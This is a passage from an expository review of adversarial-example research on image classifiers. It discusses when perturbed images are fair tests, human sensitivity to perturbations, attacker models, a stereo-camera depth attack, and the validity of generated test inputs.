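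Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this prediction. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, as Shamir and colleagues had done, and applied random changes of equal size along it and away from it. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to the off-manifold changes. As they strengthened the robust training, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply. The gradients of networks trained at an intermediate strength most resembled the score of a diffusion model, which points towards more probable images. Three different training methods produced the same pattern. The result depends on a rough approximation of the manifold, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training works this way.

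Samples from a perceptual manifold are produced by following the gradient, so the two sets of results fit together. In an ordinary network, a short climb in off-manifold directions is enough for high confidence, and the image still looks like noise. Robust training weakens the network's response in those directions. The climb then has to go further, along directions in which photographs vary, and it sometimes produces an image of a horse. This would lower the participation ratio even if the extent of the region had not caused the network's fragility. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features cannot explain why the whole region contracts, but a network that does not use such features would also need a longer climb. This account has a gap, because Srinivas and colleagues measured directions at photographs, while the climbs begin at noise images far from any photograph.

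Together, the results support the off-manifold view's claim that ordinary training leaves networks too sensitive in directions that lead away from natural images. They do not support the idea that leaving natural images is enough to cause an error. A robust network correctly labels many perturbed photographs that are just as far off the manifold, so the errors come from how the ordinary network responds to them. The account of Salvatore and colleagues does not require the perturbed image to be off the manifold, because a "cat" region that comes close to every image could also contain natural images of other things.

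## When a perturbed image is a fair test of a classifier

A perturbed photograph can lie off the manifold of natural images and still clearly show a cat. Researchers who accept this disagree about what it means when a classifier labels the picture "lorry". Some excuse the error because the classifier was never trained on such pictures. Others take it as proof that the classifier never learned what a cat is. A third group thinks that whether the test is fair depends on its purpose.

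### Errors outside the training distribution

The case for excusing these errors starts from statistical learning theory, which assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution and guarantees nothing about other distributions. Kindermans and Staats point out that adversarial examples clearly come from a different distribution, because classifiers get far more of them wrong. Errors on them therefore don't violate the theory's guarantees.

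The guarantee concerns averages, however. If N test images are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − α the error rate measured on them differs from the true error rate by at most

√( ln(2/α) / 2N ).

For 10,000 images and an α of 5%, this is 1.4 percentage points. The formula does not refer to any particular image, so a classifier with a true error rate of 1% may still mislabel the clearest image of a cat in the collection.

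The argument therefore applies to more errors than its supporters probably want to excuse. On the two concentric spheres, the attacked points were exactly as probable as the originals, and the errors still broke no guarantee, because an attacker chooses points instead of drawing them at random. The argument would also apply to errors on ordinary new photographs. Kindermans and Staats mention evidence that the distribution changed even when researchers tried to build a new test set for ImageNet, and few people would excuse a classifier for failing on those pictures.

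Kindermans and Staats use "excusable" more narrowly, for errors on difficult pictures that lie close to the true boundary between the classes. By that standard, most of the ordinary adversarial errors on their Squiggles curves were inexcusable even though the images were off the manifold, because many of the curves visibly crossed themselves. This definition is more useful, but applying it requires knowing the right answer.

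### Whether the classifier has learned the concept

Goodfellow and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of error. They argued that classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the label, and compared them to a Potemkin village. They found this especially disappointing because researchers often use a network's internal values to measure how alike two pictures look. That measure must be flawed if the network represents two pictures that no person can tell apart as completely different classes.

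*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the goal of robustness using an imagined labelling oracle O. The oracle, in practice a group of people, assigns every possible image either a class or ⊥, which means that the image has no label. A robust classifier should agree with O on every image that O assigns a class, including images that the data distribution never produces.

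They assume that natural images are only part of the images people can label. This is plausible because the set of recognisable cat pictures, like a network's perceptual manifold, extends in all n directions of image space. A slightly perturbed photograph leaves the data manifold but stays well inside the recognisable set.

The verdict ⊥, which means that people would not give an image any class, excludes some unfair tests from the comparison. Pure noise gets ⊥, so if a network confidently labels it "cat", that label does not conflict with a human label. People easily label a perturbed photograph, so it stays in the comparison.

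When a classifier mislabels a perturbed photograph of a cat, the error shows that its criterion for "cat" agrees with ours on photographs but differs on images close to them. The classifier may still have learned something about cats, since the wrong-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks use patterns that do predict the class. Similarly, a child who picks out cats by their collars will do well on a street where every cat wears one. Taking off a collar is a fair way to find out what the child has learned, even if no cat on that street ever goes without one.

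### Who decides the right answer

Testing a classifier on a perturbed image requires knowing the image's right label. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, contrast this with whether a number is prime, which does not depend on anyone's opinion. A perturbed image probably no longer matches a photograph of any real scene, and without a real object, it is hard to say what its true class is. Like most researchers, they assume that a small perturbation leaves the class unchanged and keep the label that people gave the original. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly describe adversarial training as relying on a labeller that copies labels from nearby points.

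Copying fails if the perturbation really changes what the picture shows. For an image x with label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest such perturbation as

ε*(x) = minimum of ‖δ‖ such that O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥.

A perturbed image can safely keep the original image's label only if the perturbation budget ε is smaller than ε*(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the correct label of x. With a larger budget, a classifier that gives every perturbed version of x the same label must be wrong about some of them.

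They tested this on 100 MNIST digits. For each digit, their program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the budget. They also altered some digits by hand. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit.

| Largest change per pixel | Made by program | Made by hand |
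|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A mathematical proof showed that one published network would keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any perturbation of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network's labels matched people's on only 60% of the digits altered by program and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but for many of the images it covered, the label copied from the original image was wrong. Tramèr and colleagues also found that the labels from networks more robust to ordinary attacks differed from people's more often on these digits.

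A better measure of distance would be hard to construct. If a distance always ranked images of the same class as closer than images of other classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would be perfect, so constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task.

The problem is much smaller for photographs at the usual perturbation sizes. A change of 0.3 on MNIST is about 76 brightness steps, compared with 8 in the standard CIFAR-10 test. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a perturbation of L2 length 19. An attack at 8/255 on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can reach a length of only about 12, and it has to spread the change over the whole picture. But some photographs have no single right label even before an attack. Kindermans and Staats mention an ImageNet picture that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. If a perturbation moves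 the classifier's answer from one to the other, it is not clear that the classifier has made a mistake.

### Whether perturbations affect people

If people also respond to adversarial perturbations, their labels are a less independent standard than they seem. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on 38 people. They computed perturbations against ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by 32 steps, which people could notice but which would not change the class they chose if they had unlimited time.

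Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns that interrupted visual processing. People then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Short exposure makes people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect becomes measurable. It also leaves the brain less time to use feedback, which ordinary image networks lack.

Elsayed and colleagues used two control conditions to test simpler explanations. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its overall statistics but misaligned it with the picture. If perturbations merely made pictures harder to see, the flipped version should cause a similar number of errors. In the other, they showed people something that was neither a cat nor a dog, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of the two. Both available answers were wrong, so this tested whether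 the perturbation influenced which one people chose. They concluded that perturbations that transfer well between networks also influence how people classify images under time pressure.

Later studies removed the time pressure. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone showed people images that had fooled networks and asked them to guess the network's label from a set of options. They did better than chance. However, many of the images were artificial patterns rather than slightly altered photographs, and guessing a network's label is different from seeing the object. In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two perturbed copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy perturbed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two steps.

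A forced choice of this kind can detect a faint bias, but it does not show that anyone would call the picture a cat. These studies also do not show that an imperceptible perturbation changes the judgement of someone who has time to look. They do suggest that human vision is weakly sensitive to patterns in some perturbations, as we would expect if networks rely partly on features that really distinguish the classes. A perturbed photograph is therefore a fair test of whether a classifier has learned a concept, as long as people with enough time still agree on its label.

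### Accuracy in normal use

Other purposes require different tests. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the goals of a piece of research should determine its methods, and that many papers on adversarial examples do not make their goals clear.

Someone who wants to know how often a classifier will be wrong in normal use should test it on a random sample of the pictures it will meet. Perturbed images belong in that sample only as often as they occur. Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors of *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, adds that this frequency is rarely zero and rarely one. If a share p of the pictures comes from an attacker, the overall error rate is

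(1 − p) × e + p × a,

where e is the error rate on unaltered pictures and a is the error rate under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has an e of 6.4% and an a of 24.7%. The best ordinary network has an e of 0.5%, and we can assume that its a is 100%. The robust network makes fewer errors overall only if p is above 7.3%. An earlier comparison that Goodfellow cites gave a similar figure of 7.1% for one defended network, and found no value of p at which another was the best choice.

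This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but it shows why low robust accuracy is a poor guide to everyday performance. If nobody attacks the classifier, the ordinary network is a much better choice.

### What attackers can do

People usually worry about adversarial examples for security reasons. For security, it matters little whether an image is natural, because attackers can use any picture that serves their purpose. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve, and looked for a real case of each kind.

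| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An appearance indistinguishable from a given original | None found |
| The content of a given original | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An appearance that arouses no suspicion | A disguise that defeats face recognition while guards watch |
| A certain message or function, in any form | Spam and malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone with a fake face |

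The standard test gives the attacker a random picture and allows only tiny changes to it. The attackers in these examples don't face those limits. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the video or add a thick border because viewers will put up with it, and spammers can design their pictures from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues made this argument in 2018, before people routinely passed pictures to vision-language models, but it still applies. Someone who glances at a picture before giving it to a model rarely has the original for comparison, so the attacker only needs a picture that looks innocent.

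A popular example in the literature is a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Either method works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind can blow them over.

An attacker can also succeed without perturbing any images, by submitting ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. This would take about 200 attempts on average against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 16 against the most robust one, so adversarial training makes the simplest attack easier.

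Robustness to small changes also gives little protection against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues took an MNIST network trained to withstand changes of 0.3 per pixel and altered only the background, leaving the digits readable. The network labelled none of the altered pictures correctly. Drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle also made the network mislabel it, typically after about six attempts. Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing defences on families of content-preserving changes that the defenders did not use in training.

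Goodfellow argued that the volume of a classifier's errors usually doesn't matter, whereas his co-authors thought a classifier should be easier to attack if it is wrong across a larger volume of the available pictures. The single-step attack picks one point near each picture. Together these points have zero volume, yet most undefended networks misclassify most of them. An attacker cares about how easy an error is to find, whether it recurs and whether other networks share it. By those criteria, small perturbations reveal a serious weakness, even if real attackers would exploit it with larger changes.

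Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, provide a recent example of an attack that needs no imperceptible changes. They studied stereo cameras, which estimate distance from the shift of an object between two views. The distance is

Z = f × B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the two lenses and d is the shift in pixels. Suppose that f is 700 and B is 0.12 metres, so that an object 12 metres away shifts by 7 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 3 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. A shift of 10 pixels would put the object at 8.4 metres, and a shift of 4 pixels at 21 metres.

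Bhupathiraju and colleagues traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, and used repeating patterns to control the error precisely. With one commercial camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking. They used no adversarial machine learning, although learned depth models had a similar weakness.

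These patterns are plainly visible and are part of a real scene in front of a real camera. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), stripes on a fence can have the same effect. The lead researcher, Sara Rampazzi, notes that such errors can happen naturally. The system estimates distance instead of choosing a class, so the study is not direct evidence about classifiers. It does show that an attack can work without leaving the space of natural images, and that a weakness an attacker can exploit may also be an ordinary safety problem.

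### Valid inputs in software testing

The fairness of test images is a practical question for software engineers, who use programs to generate large numbers of them. A square-root function can reject a negative number, but an animal classifier given a picture of a car will still label it as an animal, and engineers would learn nothing useful from counting that as a failure.

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) checked automatically whether test pictures were valid. They trained an image model on the classifier's training data and called a picture invalid if the model gave it too low a probability. For handwritten digits, they set the threshold at the value that best separated digits from pictures of clothes. The check rejected an average of 42% of the pictures from three well-known test generators, and it rejected every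 picture from one of them.

The rejected pictures also distorted coverage, the share of the network's neurons that at least one test activates. Engineers often judge a set of tests by this measure. In one example, the valid tests had a coverage of 69%, and adding the rejected pictures raised it to 81%. Higher coverage may therefore only mean that the set contains more invalid pictures.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people whether rejected pictures were unreadable, which Dola and colleagues did not do. They define a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign a label from the task, whether or not it looks realistic. They recruited 220 people, showed each picture to two of them, and set aside pictures on which the two disagreed. The table gives results for the generators DLFuzz, which adds faint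 noise to the pixels, and Sinvad, which changes the latent vector of a generative model.

| Data and generator | Accepted by the check of Dola and colleagues | Valid according to people | Valid pictures that kept the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST, Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 58% |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN, Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% |
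| ImageNet, Sinvad | 100% | 60% | 83% |

The first row is the case most like an adversarial example. The check rejected about six in ten of these digits, largely because their backgrounds were no longer completely black, yet people could read them all and almost always saw the original digit. In the fourth row, the check accepted every house number that Sinvad produced. People found most of them valid, but they still saw the original digit in only 9% of the valid ones. The classifier's changed answer may have been correct for most of the others. Closeness to the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether a changed answer is a mistake.

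On ImageNet, the check accepted every picture, including those that people described as showing no real object. Riccio and Tonella think the image model had learned so many small details from this varied collection that it could reconstruct almost any picture. Across all the data, two automatic checks agreed with people 78% of the time. The ImageNet results are less reliable because they come from only 20 pictures per generator, all supposed to show pizza.

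Better generators have not solved the problem of changed labels. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) had 364 people judge pictures from three kinds of image model. It left out automatic checks because these do not test whether the label has changed. In the least successful case it reports for diffusion models, a house-number classifier appeared to fail on 95 pictures. Both judges accepted only 22 as valid, and just 4 still showed the original digit. For pictures of pizza, by contrast, 63 of 73 apparent failures were genuine.

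Recent methods combine automatic checks with human judgement. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), Ghobari, Amini and colleagues compare each altered picture with its original on 13 measures and refer uncertain cases to a person. They tried this on photographs of power-grid equipment with artificial snow added. A picture is not a fair test if the snow hides the equipment from an expert. The method averaged 97% accuracy, but people must first label part of each new collection. Weissl and colleagues ask people separately whether a picture looks realistic, whether it keeps its label and whether they are unsure, so an unrealistic picture does not automatically count as invalid.

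*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) describes test pictures made by changing the captions given to an image generator. These pictures lie between real photographs and pictures unlike the training data. An automatic detector checks whether each one contains the intended object. In a comparison with human answers on 700 pictures, the detector found the object in 84% of the pictures where people saw it (its recall). This figure does not measure how many unsuitable pictures the detector let through. Networks trained for robustness did no better than ordinary networks on the test pictures.

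Riccio and Tonella consider pixel perturbations more relevant to security testing than to testing whether software works as intended, since a camera is unlikely to produce such changes unless it malfunctions. Gilmer and colleagues, writing about security, found no real attack that requires the perturbations to be invisible. Researchers in each field thus give the other field as the main reason to study tiny perturbations. The strongest reason is probably that they reveal what a classifier has learned, as Goodfellow and colleagues originally argued.

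### A photograph of a perturbed print

A 2016 experiment by Kurakin and colleagues casts doubt on the claim that no camera would produce an adversarial image. They printed perturbed ImageNet pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. With single-step perturbations of 16 brightness levels, the classifier mislabelled roughly two thirds of them, compared with about a fifth of the photographs of unaltered prints. Elsayed and colleagues note that the perturbations survived changes in lighting and the effects of the camera.

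A photograph of a printed adversarial example is natural in the sense that an ordinary camera took it and it shows a real object, a sheet of paper. If the population is every photograph that a phone could take, this one lies inside its support. But being in the support is a weak test, because sensor noise could in principle produce almost any picture. The photograph may still have a low density, since hardly anyone prints adversarial examples. That density depends on what people choose to photograph, though, and one determined attacker could raise it for a particular camera.

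The photograph also differs from the training data because it shows a print instead of an animal, and the print carries an unfamiliar pattern. The classifier labelled most of the unaltered prints correctly, so the additional errors on the altered prints come from the pattern. It remains unclear whether a pattern on paper counts as a departure from natural images when paint on a wall or stripes on a fence do not. Kindermans and Staats observe that lenses and compression already make it extremely hard to decide whether an ordinary photograph is on the manifold. Printing and photographing the picture adds further distortions of the same kind.

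The right label is a little easier to settle than for a digital image. If "cat" is the right answer for a photograph of the unaltered print, even though the photograph strictly shows paper, it is also right for the perturbed one, because people see the same cat in both. The photograph of the perturbed print is a fair test of the concept and a valid software test by Riccio and Tonella's definition. It is also a fair security test if the attacker can place a print in front of the camera. It has almost no bearing on accuracy in normal use, because such photographs are rare. None of these judgements requires deciding whether the photograph is on the manifold.

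### Errors or artefacts

People's labels determine whether the answer "lorry" is wrong, but they don't explain the pattern that produced it. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that some of the patterns networks respond to may be artefacts in the scientific sense, meaning effects that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a naive viewer may mistake a lens flare for an object in the scene, while a photographer can use it to work out where the light came from. Similarly, the change in pitch of a passing siren can mislead a listener, but someone who understands the Doppler effect can use it to calculate the siren's speed.

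Buckner was responding to evidence that networks use predictive features people cannot see. He thought researchers should find out how such features arise before deciding whether to remove, ignore or learn from them. A pattern that predicts "cat" might reflect the fine structure of fur, a real property of cats that our eyes miss. It might also come from how a particular kind of camera or compression setting renders fur, in which case it would be informative only for pictures made the same way.

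The wrong-label experiment cannot show whether a feature is tied to the animal or to the camera equipment, because its training and test images came from the same collection, where either kind of feature could predict the class. Researchers could photograph the same animals with different cameras and compression settings and check whether the feature still predicts the class. If it does not, the perturbed image has revealed a dependence on equipment that would also cause errors on ordinary photographs taken with new equipment.
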